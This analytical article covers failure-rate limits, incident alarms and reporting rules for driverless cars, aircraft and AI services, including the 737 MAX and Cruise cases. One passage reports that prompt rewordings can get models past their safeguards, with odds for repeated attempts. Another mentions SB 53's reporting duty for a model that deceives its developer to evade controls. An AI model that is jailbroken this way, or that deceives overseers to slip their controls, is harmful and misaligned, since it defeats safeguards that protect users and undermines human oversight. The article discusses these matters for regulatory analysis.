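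Aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour applies to a failure condition of the whole aircraft system. For the software inside, the FAA asks for development assurance instead of a failure rate. It would also reject a design in which one network's mistake could cause a catastrophe. A certificate for the network alone is therefore stricter than aviation's rules because it requires a failure rate for software, but weaker because it allows the whole safety case to rest on one component.

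The units also differ, since the test estimates a probability per altered image and the limit is per hour. A camera that takes ten images a second takes 36,000 an hour, so if any single misreading could cause a crash, the limit would have to be about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ per image. If a crash requires several misreadings in a row, the tester has to know how often they occur together.

Levy and Perl note that the developer can calculate the required sample in advance with Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error. Let δ be the limit and α the accepted chance of a wrong pass. Even if the estimated failure rate is zero, the required number of images is

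n = ln(1/α) ÷ (2δ²)

For a limit of 10⁻⁹ and 99% confidence, the test would need 4.6 ÷ (2 × 10⁻¹⁸), or 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images. At a million images a second, it would take about 73,000 years. Counting failures instead would require 4.6 billion images without a failure, which would take 77 minutes at the same speed, though the images would still have to represent everything the car might see.

The estimates are also too coarse for such a low limit. In one check on a language model with random typing errors, the method put the rate of correct results at 94.44% when the true figure was 94.61%. The error of 0.17 percentage points is impressively small for ordinary purposes, but it is 1.7 million times the limit. For that kind of input, the scores often don't follow a normal distribution, and the formal guarantee then fails. The sample also leaves out images that the network misreads before anyone alters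 them, so the estimates measure stability rather than accuracy.

Levy and Perl present the braking system as a proof of concept and call for tests on a real one. Their better idea is to have an authority publish the limit before the test, so that the developer can't choose one that its model happens to meet. They also divide the limit among conditions such as glare and scratched lenses, weighted by how often each occurs. The limit for a general-purpose AI service could be divided among kinds of request in the same way.

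### Can the method carry over?

Khlaaf makes the most basic objection and argues that a general-purpose model has too many uses for anyone to evaluate its overall risk. The same model may write poems, check contracts and advise a parent about a child's fever. Aviation regulators, by contrast, certify a particular type of aircraft for particular conditions, and have no procedure for certifying a "generic" vehicle.

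Failure rates are harder to apply to deliberate misuse because attackers search for dangerous inputs, so those inputs don't arrive at a stable frequency. If one wording in a million gets past a model's safeguards, it will rarely come up in ordinary use until someone finds it and posts it online. Levy and Perl cite work by Stanovsky and colleagues in which minor changes to a prompt's form switched leading models between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5 to 20% of the time. If each rewording had an independent 5% chance of working, an attacker would have better than even odds of succeeding within 14 attempts.

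Their certificate excludes attacks for this reason. A more suitable measure would be the time and skill a capable attacker needs to succeed, which doesn't convert into a rate per hour.

Frequent updates matter less for a large service than for a fleet of cars. In the hypothetical service, a version that runs for 30 days accumulates 3 billion user-hours, which could support a rate of 10⁻⁹ failures per user-hour if the operator learned of every failure. The risk during those 30 days is the greater concern. Releasing the update to 1% of users for the first three days would provide 3 million user-hours, enough to support a rate of 10⁻⁶. A rarer fault could still go unnoticed and then reach everyone, because one model serves every session.

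The reply to these objections is to set limits for each use and each level of harm. Khlaaf herself recommends a version of this, adapting the operational design domain from driverless cars. An assessor would define where a model will work, who will use it and what it may affect, then assess the risks of each intended application separately.

Consider questions about medicine doses in the invented service. If one request in 1,000 is such a question, the service answers 730 million a year. Suppose the model suggests a dangerous dose once in 100,000 answers, and one person in 100 who receives such an answer dies. Without a safeguard, the expected number of deaths is

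730 million × 10⁻⁵ × 0.01 = 73 a year

A separate program that checks doses against a medical database could reduce this to fewer than one a year if it missed at most one dangerous answer in 100. By the rule of three, the program would need to catch all of 300 staged dangerous answers to support that miss rate. The model would also need to answer 300,000 dosing questions without a dangerous answer to support its own failure rate. Both tests are feasible, and neither requires estimating the failure rate of the whole chatbot.

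As in other two-channel designs, both channels may make the same mistake. If the checker were another copy of the same model, it might accept the doses that the first copy got wrong. The calculation also depends on the staged answers resembling the model's real mistakes. Engineers can investigate both problems far more easily for a dose checker than for a chatbot whose output could be about anything.

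Separate failure-rate limits for each type of use suit a service with a known purpose, such as renewing prescriptions or handling insurance claims. An open chatbot will always receive requests that nobody listed. Its operator can partly address this by sorting a sample of real conversations by type of use, setting limits for the most dangerous types, and making the model decline or hand over requests for which it has no evidence of safety. Each of these measures makes the chatbot somewhat less useful, so companies that compete for users have a reason to do less than a regulator would want.

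## Counting incidents and setting alarm thresholds

An operator can turn a tolerable failure rate into an alarm by calculating how many incidents to expect in a month, then choosing a count high enough to be surprising. Suppose a regulator tolerates one incident of some kind per million hours, and a fleet runs for 2 million hours a month:

10⁻⁶ per hour × 2 million hours = 2 incidents a month

Some months will have none and others four or five, even if nothing has changed. If incidents occur independently at a constant rate, the Poisson distribution gives the chance of exactly k incidents when m are expected:

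P(k) = e^(−m) × mᵏ ÷ k!

With m = 2, the chance of five or fewer incidents in a month is 98.3%. An alarm set at six therefore goes off by chance in about 1.7% of months, or once in five years. If the true rate doubles, m is 4 and the chance of five or fewer incidents drops to 79%. The alarm then goes off in about 21% of months, so it takes nearly five months on average to catch the doubling.

Lowering the alarm to five would catch a doubling in 37% of months, but it would also produce a false alarm every 19 months. Increasing the operating hours improves detection much more. A fleet that runs 20 million hours a month would have an expected count of 20 incidents, and an alarm set at 31 would catch a doubling in about 94% of months, with false alarms in 1.4%. Small operators can't get this kind of warning from their own records, which is a reason for a regulator to pool data from fleets that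 run the same software.

### Adding up the months

The monthly alarm uses only the current month's count. Five incidents a month for four months in a row would never set it off, although 20 incidents when eight were expected is strong evidence that something is wrong.

A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, is a running total. Each month the operator adds the number of incidents and subtracts three, a value between the two incidents expected at the tolerated rate and the four expected if that rate doubles. If the total falls below zero, the operator resets it to zero. If the alarm threshold is five, monthly counts of 4, 5, 3 and 5 give totals of 1, 3, 3 and 5, so the alarm goes off in the fourth month even though no single month reached six incidents.

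The table compares the two methods for this fleet. It assumes that the running total is at zero when the rate doubles.

| Alarm | Average time between false alarms | Average time to catch a doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 6 incidents in one month | 5 years | 4.7 months |
| CUSUM reaches 4 | 7 years | 4.2 months |
| 7 incidents in one month | 18 years | 9.0 months |
| CUSUM reaches 5 | 16 years | 5.2 months |

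The CUSUM's advantage is small if the operator tolerates a false alarm every few years, but large if false alarms must be much rarer. If they must occur less than once in 15 years, the CUSUM detects the doubling nearly four months sooner, which spares the public about eight incidents.

A CUSUM responds more slowly than a monthly alarm to a sudden jump in incidents. If a faulty update causes seven incidents in a month, a monthly alarm set at seven goes off at once, but a CUSUM that starts the month at zero only reaches four. An operator can run both alarms but will then have more false alarms to investigate. The operator also has to adjust the amount the CUSUM subtracts whenever the fleet's hours change, or fleet growth alone will set off the alarm.

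A sequential test suits a one-time decision, such as whether a new fleet meets its limit. The operator subtracts 2.9 from the total each month and never resets it. If the total reaches +4.25, the operator concludes that the rate is double the limit, and if it reaches −4.25, that the rate is tolerable. The chance of reaching either conclusion when the other is true is about 5%. The test takes about four months on average, while a fixed-length test would need eight or nine months for the same accuracy. But the sequential test has no fixed end date and occasionally runs much longer. It also assumes that the rate stays constant, so a fault that arrives halfway through can go undetected because of the good months before it.

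### Failures too rare to count

None of these methods works for catastrophic failures. If the regulator tolerates one per billion hours, a fleet the size of the one in the example would average one every 42 years at that limit. Even if its true rate were ten times the limit, it would have a 79% chance of going a year without one. The operator could only set the alarm to trigger at the first failure, after people had already died.

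Operators therefore count precursors, such as near misses. If one precursor in 1,000 leads to a catastrophe, a limit of 10⁻⁹ catastrophes per hour corresponds to a limit of 10⁻⁶ precursors per hour, or two a month for this fleet. Operators can then reuse the alarms above.

Counting precursors works only if they share causes with catastrophes and the proportion that turn into catastrophes stays about the same. Suppose a software update halves the number of precursors to one a month by fixing the harmless kind, and the proportion that end in catastrophe rises from one in 1,000 to one in 100. The catastrophe rate is then five times higher, but the alarm is less likely to go off because there are fewer precursors.

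The best-known fixed ratio comes from Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurer. In 1931 he proposed that for every major injury at work there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents without injury. Safety managers have often taken this to mean that reducing small accidents will also reduce deaths. Managers at BP's refinery in Texas City tracked the rate of personal injuries, which was a poor guide to the risk of an explosion because slips and falls have different causes from an overfilled column of flammable liquid. An explosion there killed 15 workers in 2005.

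Waymo's crash record is further evidence against a fixed ratio. Its published rates imply about 182 injury crashes through June 2026. About three of these, or one in 61, caused serious injury or death. The human benchmark implies roughly one in 17, and at that ratio Waymo would have had about 11 serious crashes. Three crashes are too few for a precise ratio, but the gap is too wide to attribute to chance alone.

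A precursor is most useful when investigators can trace how it would lead to harm. In July 2026 the head of NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, said that self-driving car companies must quickly address a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026). A car that blocks a fire engine may injure nobody, but it is easy to see how a similar delay could kill someone. Yet NHTSA's crash-reporting order doesn't require the company to report the incident if the car touches nothing and causes no collision.

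### Who has to report what

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) applies to the companies it names, which numbered 106 in May 2026. It covers driverless systems and driver assistance that steers and controls speed while a person watches the road. A company must report within five days any crash that kills anyone, sends anyone to a hospital, sets off an airbag or involves hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or other person outside a car. For driverless systems, the five-day deadline also applies if any vehicle has to be towed. Companies must report less serious driverless crashes by the 15th of the following month if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, the car hit something or it was the only vehicle involved.

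The company must report a crash if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, and it doesn't have to decide who was at fault. The deadline starts when the company hears of the crash from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, even if it hasn't verified the facts. Late or untruthful reports can cost up to $27,874 per violation per day.

NHTSA considered and rejected changes to the order in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026). It declined to require reports of near misses because they would increase the burden on companies. It also believes that reports of minor "fender benders" are less likely to lead to useful investigations, which fits the evidence against treating every small accident as a precursor of a large one. But that evidence supports choosing near misses carefully rather than collecting none, as NHTSA now does under the order.

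The EU's AI Act has a narrower trigger for reporting. *Article 73*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure and violations of fundamental rights. According to DATUREX's *Art. 73 AI Act*, providers must report as soon as they establish a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and within 15 days at most. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

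Article 73 took effect in August 2026 but applies to almost nothing yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules that define high-risk systems. Those rules now start in December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and in August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, whose makers already report incidents under separate law.

Since August 2025, Article 55 of the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The voluntary code of practice adds deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

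California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services office. These include a catastrophe, a loss of control that injures or kills someone, and theft of a model that leads to injury or death. The law also covers one kind of precursor to harm: a developer must report a model that deceives it to get around its controls outside a test, if this materially raises the risk of catastrophe, even if nobody is hurt.

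New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) finds the two laws similar in scope but notes that New York allows 72 hours to report an incident, while California allows 15 days. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), the 72 hours begin once a developer has facts that support a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, so it can't delay its report by prolonging its investigation.

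| Rule | In force in December 2026? | Trigger | Deadline | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NHTSA's order | Yes | A crash with the system on in the last 30 seconds | 5 days, or the 15th of the next month | Each report, with redactions, updated monthly |
| EU, high-risk systems | Formally, but the definition of high-risk doesn't apply yet | Serious harm that the system probably caused | 2 to 15 days | No individual reports |
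| EU, most capable general-purpose models | Yes | Serious incident | Without undue delay | No individual reports |
| California | Yes | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Anonymized yearly summary from 2027 |
| New York | From January 1, 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Anonymized yearly summary from 2028 |

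How the counts can be used depends on what triggers a report. NHTSA's trigger is the best suited to an alarm because two companies will usually record a crash in the same way. Under the EU's rule for high-risk systems, the count depends on how readily each provider accepts that its own system was to blame. The state laws will probably produce too few reports for a statistical alarm, and they leave out most ordinary harm.

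### Incidents without hours

Even a complete count of incidents doesn't give a failure rate without a measure of how much the system was used. NHTSA's data page, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, warns that companies don't have to submit how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles travel.

Commenters asked NHTSA to collect mileage, and it refused. The agency described the order as an early-warning mechanism that isn't designed for "apples-to-apples" comparisons, and said it can ask for mileage when it investigates a company. It estimates that the order takes companies 19,208 hours of work a year, at two hours per crash report. If each of the 67 companies expected to report driverless crashes spent another two hours a month on a mileage figure, the total would rise by about 1,600 hours, or 8%. That seems a small amount of extra work for being able to calculate a rate.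 Mileage is harder to collect for driver assistance, because the cars are mostly privately owned and some can't send much data to their makers.

AI incident databases also lack hours of use, and they are less complete. The AI Incident Database, a public collection begun in 2020, relies heavily on news stories, as does the AI Incidents Monitor run by the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries. The European Commission wants its own incident reporting to match the OECD's framework where possible, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* (2025). Common definitions would make the counts easier to combine, but calculating a failure rate per hour would still require data on hours of use.

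Suppose a database lists 200 chatbot incidents one year and 300 the next, while use of chatbots triples. The rate per hour of use has halved, even though the count rose by half. If journalists also became twice as likely to report an incident, the true rate fell by three-quarters. The list alone is not enough to distinguish these cases. These databases are still useful for learning what kinds of failure occur, and a developer can learn what to test from a single well-described case.

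### Crashes that go unreported

A manufacturer can undercount incidents if its cars don't report every crash. When NHTSA closed an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot driver-assistance system in 2024, it found that, for the most part, Tesla received crash data from its cars only when an airbag or a similar explosive device had gone off. Airbags deployed in 18% of the crashes that US police recorded in 2021. A car can hit a pedestrian without setting off an airbag, and Tesla might then learn of the crash only if someone reported it. NHTSA also warns that a manufacturer whose cars send back more data may report more crashes than a rival whose cars are no safer.

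Attributing an incident to the software is just as difficult. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, identified three fatal crashes from federal records in which one of Tesla's systems was reportedly on. (FSD is Tesla's more advanced driver-assistance software.) Under NHTSA's definition, a system counts as on even if the driver switched it off 20 seconds before the crash, or tried to switch it on but it didn't engage. This broad definition prevents a company from leaving out a crash because the software handed back control at the last moment, but it also means a report doesn't establish that the software caused the crash.

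Outsiders can count the crashes in NHTSA's public data but often can't tell what went wrong. Companies may ask the agency to withhold the description of the crash, the software version and whether the car was within its operational design domain (the conditions it was designed for).

Missing reports can keep an alarm from going off. If the operator in the first example heard of only half its incidents, a doubling of the incident rate would produce an average of two reports a month, which is what the operator expects at the normal rate. The alarm at six would then go off in 1.7% of months instead of 21%. If the operator later improved its crash detection and heard of every incident, its reports would double even though the vehicles drove no differently.

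## When a known defect grounds an aircraft

An aircraft that met every limit at certification can turn out years later to have a dangerous defect. Regulators let most defective aircraft keep flying for a limited time, called the reaction time, until mechanics fix them, because grounding them all would force airlines to cancel flights over defects that might cause one accident in a century. European and British regulators have a formula for the longest reaction time they should accept. The FAA instead estimates how many people the defect would kill.

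### Turning a rate into a deadline

The formula comes from GM 21.A.3B(d)(4), guidance that EASA and the British regulator both use. It starts from a limit of 10⁻⁷ catastrophes per flight hour for all failures of the aircraft together, the total that British regulators first set for Concorde. Over a life of 60,000 flight hours, this gives each aircraft an allowance of

10⁻⁷ × 60,000 = 0.006 catastrophes

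Three-quarters of the allowance covers risks in the original design, and the remaining 0.0015 is for defects that come to light in service. The guidance assumes ten such episodes in an aircraft's life, so each gets a tenth of that, or 1.5 × 10⁻⁴. If a defect causes catastrophes at a rate of r per hour, flying for T hours uses up rT of the allowance. The longest acceptable time is therefore

T = 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ ÷ r

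The table assumes that each aircraft flies 3,000 hours a year.

| Catastrophes per hour due to the defect | Hours allowed | Calendar time | Calendar time if 2,000 aircraft have the defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10⁻⁸ | 3,750 | 15 months | 5 months |
| 10⁻⁷ | 1,500 | 6 months | 2 months |
| 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 750 | 3 months | 1 month |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 300 | 5 weeks | 12 days |
| 10⁻⁶ | 150 | 3 weeks | 6 days |
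| 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 75 | 9 days | 3 days |
| Above 2 × 10⁻⁶ | None | Grounded | Grounded |

These times are averages over the affected aircraft. If airlines repair them at a steady pace, the last one can wait about twice as long as the table shows.

Without the cut-off at 2 × 10⁻⁶, the formula would let an aircraft with a defect at 10⁻⁵ fly for another 15 hours. That would hardly change the aircraft's lifetime risk, but passengers on those flights would face a hundred times the total risk that regulators accept. Above the cut-off, regulators may still let a crew fly the aircraft back to base without passengers.

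The last column reflects another limit, under which the whole fleet may have at most 0.1 expected catastrophes before the repairs are finished. If N aircraft each use their full share, the expected number is N × 1.5 × 10⁻⁴. This reaches 0.1 when

N = 0.1 ÷ (1.5 × 10⁻⁴) ≈ 667

The defect's rate cancels out of the comparison, so for any defect the fleet limit is the stricter of the two above about 667 aircraft. In a fleet of 2,000, each aircraft gets a third of the time the other limit would allow.

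Some of these numbers are judgments, including the assumption that an aircraft has ten serious defects in its life. If it had twenty, and flew for the full time allowed with each, its total risk would be 25% over the target. The formula also assumes a constant failure rate, as AEC's *Reaction time evaluation for events governed by wear out processes* points out. This matters little for fatigue cracks over a few months. After another 1,500 flights, an aluminum airframe that has already made 50,000 is only about 9% more likely to crack on any given flight. Applying a fleet average to the oldest aircraft is riskier, because they may already be well above the cut-off.

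### The FAA's method

Before 2011, the FAA had no formal method for assessing most airliner defects. Its engineers relied on their own judgment and, very loosely, on the certification guidance (FAA, *Risk Assessment Methodology for Transport Category Airplanes*). It introduced one, TARAM, that year, and released a revised handbook for comment in March 2025 (Dickstein, 2025, *FAA Publishes Risk Assessment Guidance for Public Comment*). By September 2026, the FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* page listed no drafts, but the agency doesn't appear to have published a final version, so the 2011 handbook is probably still in force.

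Under the FAA draft, the analyst multiplies the defect's rate by the hours the fleet will fly and the average number of deaths each occurrence would cause. For airplanes that carry fewer than 150 people, the analyst leaves out the number of people aboard. The result is then a number of "weighted events", in which an accident that kills half the people aboard counts as 0.5. The analyst compares the results with these guidelines:

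| Decision | Expected harm across the fleet | Chance of death per hour for a person aboard |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to order a repair | 3 deaths, or 0.02 weighted events, over the fleet's remaining life | 10⁻⁷ |
| Whether the repair is fast enough | 3 deaths, or 0.02 weighted events, before the repairs are done | 10⁻⁶ (consider urgent action) |
| The same, after a first catastrophic accident on a passenger flight | 1 death, or 0.0067 weighted events | 10⁻⁶ (consider urgent action) |
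| Whether to stop carrying passengers | None | 10⁻⁵ |

The two fleet guidelines agree for an airplane with 150 people aboard, since 0.02 × 150 = 3. None of the figures is binding. An FAA board makes the decision and can weigh other factors and its confidence in the estimate. The agency can also order a repair before anyone has done the calculation.

The FAA's fleet limit is stricter than the European one. If a crash kills 68% of the people aboard, the FAA's limit of 0.02 weighted events is about 0.03 crashes, compared with 0.1 in Europe. But the FAA allows more risk on any single flight. Under the same assumption, its limit for stopping passenger service corresponds to 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ crashes per hour, seven times the European cut-off, although it considers urgent action at a much lower level of risk.

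The draft also calls for best estimates instead of cautious ones, because an inflated figure for one defect could draw engineers away from a more dangerous one. If a fault has never occurred in T hours, the analyst can use a rate of 0.693/T, at which there is a 50% chance of going T hours without the fault. After a million hours, this gives 7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 × 10⁻⁶ from the same record, more than four times as high. The FAA's choice makes sense for ranking hundreds of defects, but the true rate will often be higher than the estimate.

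### A faulty entertainment unit

The draft works through an invented case in which a part in the passenger entertainment system short-circuits on an airliner that carries 78 people. This has happened nine times in 8.64 million flight hours, or 1.04 × 10⁻⁶ times per hour. One of the nine burned through its metal case. The engineer assumes that one burn-through in 20 would start an uncontrollable fire, and that nine such fires in ten would bring down the airplane. The chance that a short circuit causes a crash is then

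1/9 × 1/20 × 9/10 = 0.005

A crash of this kind kills 68% of the people aboard on average, so the risk to each of them is

1.04 × 10⁻⁶ × 0.005 × 0.68 ≈ 3.5 × 10⁻⁹ per hour

This is about a thirtieth of the individual guideline of 10⁻⁷. But the fleet will average 335 airplanes over its remaining 33 years, each flying 2.1 hours a day, or 8.5 million hours in total. Multiplying the rate by those hours gives 0.03 weighted events, which exceeds the guideline of 0.02. The engineer therefore recommends an airworthiness directive, a legal order to make the repair.

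There is no need to hurry, because an average wait of two years would add only 0.003 weighted events. The draft's example mistakenly gives 400 days until the limit is reached, while its own formula gives about 4,800 days for the current fleet. The European formula allows even more time here. At 5 × 10⁻⁹ crashes per hour, it would allow 29,000 hours, or 38 years at this airplane's rate of use.

The case for ordering the repair depends heavily on a guess about how often a burn-through causes an uncontrollable fire. If the rate were one in 40 instead of one in 20, the fleet risk would be 0.015 and the defect would pass. Elsewhere in the same example, the draft puts the rate at one in four, which would raise the fleet risk to 0.15.

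### The Boeing 787 battery

On January 7, 2013, a battery caught fire on a Boeing 787 parked in Boston. Nine days later another 787 made an emergency landing in Japan after its battery overheated. Boeing had predicted that a battery would emit smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours, but the whole fleet had flown only about 52,000. The observed rate was

2 ÷ 52,000 ≈ 3.8 × 10⁻⁵ per hour

or nearly 400 times the predicted maximum. If Boeing's prediction had been correct, there would have been about a 1 in 74,000 chance of two or more events in that time.

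The European cut-off is for catastrophes, and neither battery killed anyone. To apply it, the regulator has to ask what share of such events would destroy an airplane. The rate of catastrophes exceeds 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour if that share is more than

2 × 10⁻⁶ ÷ (3.8 × 10⁻⁵) ≈ 5%

Two events without deaths couldn't show that the share was so low. Even if half of all battery failures brought down the airplane, two in a row would end safely a quarter of the time. The 5% figure is itself rough, because the rate was estimated from only two events. At the ends of the rate's 95% confidence interval, the share that requires grounding would be 1.4% or 43%.

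The FAA grounded US-registered 787s on January 16, and other regulators followed. Investigators traced the Boston fire to a short circuit inside a battery cell but didn't establish what caused the short circuit. Boeing couldn't promise that batteries would stop failing, so its redesign also aimed to make a failure survivable. It enclosed the battery in a steel box that vents smoke out of the airplane, and flights resumed in April.

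If batteries kept failing at the observed rate, the box would have to prevent disaster in all but one of every 38,000 failures to meet the certification limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour. Engineers couldn't test that directly, but they could set a battery on fire inside the box. In January 2014 a cell failed on a parked 787 in Tokyo, and the box contained the damage.

### The 737 MAX

Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed in Indonesia on October 29, 2018, killing all 189 people aboard. A bad reading from one sensor had set off MCAS, a flight-control function that repeatedly pushed the nose down. On November 7, the FAA ordered airlines to give pilots instructions for this emergency. Boeing later said that it and the FAA had agreed to reinforce existing pilot procedures and then update the software, according to ProgramBusiness' *FAA Knew Boeing’s 737 MAX Was Risky but Allowed Flights*.

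The FAA finished its TARAM analysis on December 3. It estimated that an uncorrected MCAS could cause as many as 15 more fatal crashes over the life of a fleet of 4,800 airplanes, FlightGlobal reports. That life is about 45 years, according to Good Morning America. The FAA let the MAX keep flying. On March 10, 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed after MCAS again responded to a bad sensor reading, bringing the death toll to 346. The FAA issued its grounding order on March 13, according to its *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2022).

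Fifteen crashes sounds like an obvious reason to ground an airplane. But if each of the 4,800 airplanes flies 60,000 hours in its life, the hourly rate is only

15 ÷ (4,800 × 60,000) ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁸ crashes per hour

The European formula would have allowed about 2,900 hours at this rate, or almost a year of flying. The fleet cap wouldn't have shortened the deadline, because fewer than 400 MAXs were in service.

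The FAA's guidelines allow less time. If 350 airplanes each flew 3,000 hours a year with 180 people aboard, and a crash killed 68% of them, MCAS would cause an average of 6.7 deaths a year. The fleet would reach the guideline of three deaths in a little over five months. The 2025 draft applies a guideline of one death after a first catastrophic accident, and the fleet would reach that in under two months. The second crash came 14 weeks after the FAA finished its analysis, so the stricter deadline would already have passed. The agency could still have let the airplanes fly, since the guidelines don't require it to act.

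The estimate also fits poorly with the first crash. The MAX had been in service for only 17 months, and the fleet had probably flown less than a million hours. At 5 × 10⁻⁸ crashes per hour, the chance of at least one crash in a million hours would have been about 5%. If the FAA had instead calculated the rate from the crash record, one crash in a million hours would have given 10⁻⁶ per hour, for which the European formula allows three weeks. One crash in half a million hours would have put the MAX at the cut-off for grounding.

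One crash in a million hours gives a 95% confidence interval from about one in 40 million hours to one in 180,000, which is too wide to rule out the FAA's estimate. The agency could also argue that pilots were safer now that they had instructions. But the draft handbook tells engineers to assume that an accident will recur at the rate already seen unless circumstances indicate otherwise, and to check their estimates against past events. For the MAX, this check would at least have raised the question of whether the new instructions could make pilots 20 times less likely to crash.

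### The method or its inputs?

The House Transportation Committee's final report on the crashes discusses the FAA's risk analysis under the heading "Gambling with the Public's Safety". The committee's chairman, Peter DeFazio, said in December 2019 that the analysis assumed 99 of every 100 crews would follow the new instructions and respond correctly. If the analysis had assumed 90, the estimate would have been 150 crashes instead of 15. The European formula would then have allowed about five weeks, and the deadline would have passed two months before the second crash.

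The FAA made its estimate before it understood MCAS well. Its engineers began asking Boeing detailed questions about it in early January 2019, about a month after completing the analysis, according to The Columbian's *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight*. An FAA report found that the information Boeing had supplied was too unclear and incomplete for an independent reviewer to fully understand how MCAS worked.

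The inputs were therefore poor, but the method gave engineers little help in finding better ones. Congress ordered a review of TARAM after the crashes, and the National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) found that it had no mechanism for properly assessing how reliably crews perform and no documented way to estimate the probability of software errors. Both gaps applied to the MAX, which was dangerous because its software acted on one bad sensor and its pilots then had seconds to understand what was happening.

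The review also found that the FAA based decisions on single best estimates without fully describing their uncertainty. A board that sees only "15 crashes" can't tell whether 150 is nearly as plausible. The agency had no documented process for independent experts to check an analysis, and the National Academies learned that it had only one recognized expert on the method.

Another weakness was in deciding how quickly to act. The FAA office responsible for Boeing's airliners has since instructed its board, in a manual, to consider more than the calculated risk when deciding whether a defect is unsafe. A defect is unsafe, for example, if a foreseeable single failure could cause a catastrophe, whatever the calculated risk. But the National Academies found that decisions about urgency still depended on only two calculated figures, the expected harm over the next 90 days and the time until the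 fleet reaches its risk guideline. Boeing and the FAA already agreed that MCAS needed a repair, so the decision that mattered was how long the MAX could fly unrepaired.

A later review by the US Transportation Department's inspector general reached similar conclusions. It recommended that the FAA document how it decides whether to ground a fleet, update the data in TARAM and reconsider its numerical guidelines, according to HSToday. The FAA agreed to all seven of the review's recommendations. AVweb's *DOT's Third FAA Review Suggests 'Lessons Learned' From 737 Max* adds that the review found a lack of measurable data on human performance. The inspector general also found that the FAA took three days to ground the aircraft after the second crash because it was waiting for more detailed data, not because it was overruling its own staff.

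The 2025 draft partly addresses this by recommending that engineers recalculate the risk with high and low values for doubtful inputs, including human reliability. It has them vary only one or two inputs at a time, which the National Academies had considered too limited because several inputs can be wrong together. Even so, this test would have been useful in December 2018, because the European formula would have required grounding if about 40% of crews had failed to respond correctly.

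## When driverless fleets and AI services are suspended

Regulators and companies have stopped driverless fleets and AI models several times since 2023. No public record shows that any of them acted because a measured failure rate had crossed a preset limit. Most acted after one alarming event, or when a problem the company thought it had fixed came back.

### Cruise

On October 2, 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi stopped, then drove on and dragged her 20 feet. On October 24, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, effective immediately.

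The California DMV suspended Cruise's permits mainly because it found that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information (*DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023). Cruise had allegedly paused its video of the crash before the part that showed the car dragging a pedestrian, according to a background paper for a California State Assembly hearing (*Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations*, 2026).

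One crash is weak evidence of a failure rate, but other cars running the same software would probably have done the same in similar circumstances. The second ground for suspension may matter more for regulating by failure rate, because the regulator depends on the company for nearly all the data.

The DMV set no end date for the suspension. It gave Cruise a list of steps and would reinstate the permits only when the DMV was satisfied. Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver. It stopped its driverless cars in other states two days after the suspension. Cruise never regained the California permits, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

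### What California can restrict now

The DMV had already tried a milder measure. In August 2023 Cruise cars blocked emergency crews and froze at intersections, and one collided with a fire truck. State rules allowed the DMV only to suspend or revoke a permit, so it persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet. Halving a fleet roughly halves the expected harm across a city and can relieve blocked streets, but a person who steps in front of one of the remaining cars is in as much danger as before.

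Under rules that took effect on April 28, 2026, the California DMV can limit how many self-driving cars a company runs in an area and restrict the roads, hours, speeds and weather in which they operate. It can also require a test driver in the car. The DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) adds that local emergency officials can declare a zone off limits, and companies must direct their cars to leave it within two minutes.

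A company can ask the DMV to lift a restriction by submitting data on how it corrected the problem. The California State Assembly paper mentions no failure rate that the data must show. The DMV will be able to calculate a failure rate, though, because companies must now report their total mileage, which NHTSA has declined to collect. They must also report each time a driverless car gets stuck in a traffic lane and needs a human driver, and whether several of their cars got stuck at once.

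### Waymo's freeway rides

Waymo stopped driving on freeways at least twice in 2026. Its own committee ordered the stop in May, but the DMV acted first in November.

| Date in 2026 | What the cars did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| April 11 and 19 | In six events in Phoenix, cars drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones | Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it handled closures |
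| May 18 | Seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area | Waymo restricted freeway driving the next day, recalled 3,871 vehicles and began returning to freeways on June 25 |
| October 1 to November 6 | Eight more closed-lane events | Freeway rides continued |
| November 9 | Three more closed-lane events | The DMV banned Waymo from California freeways on November 11 |

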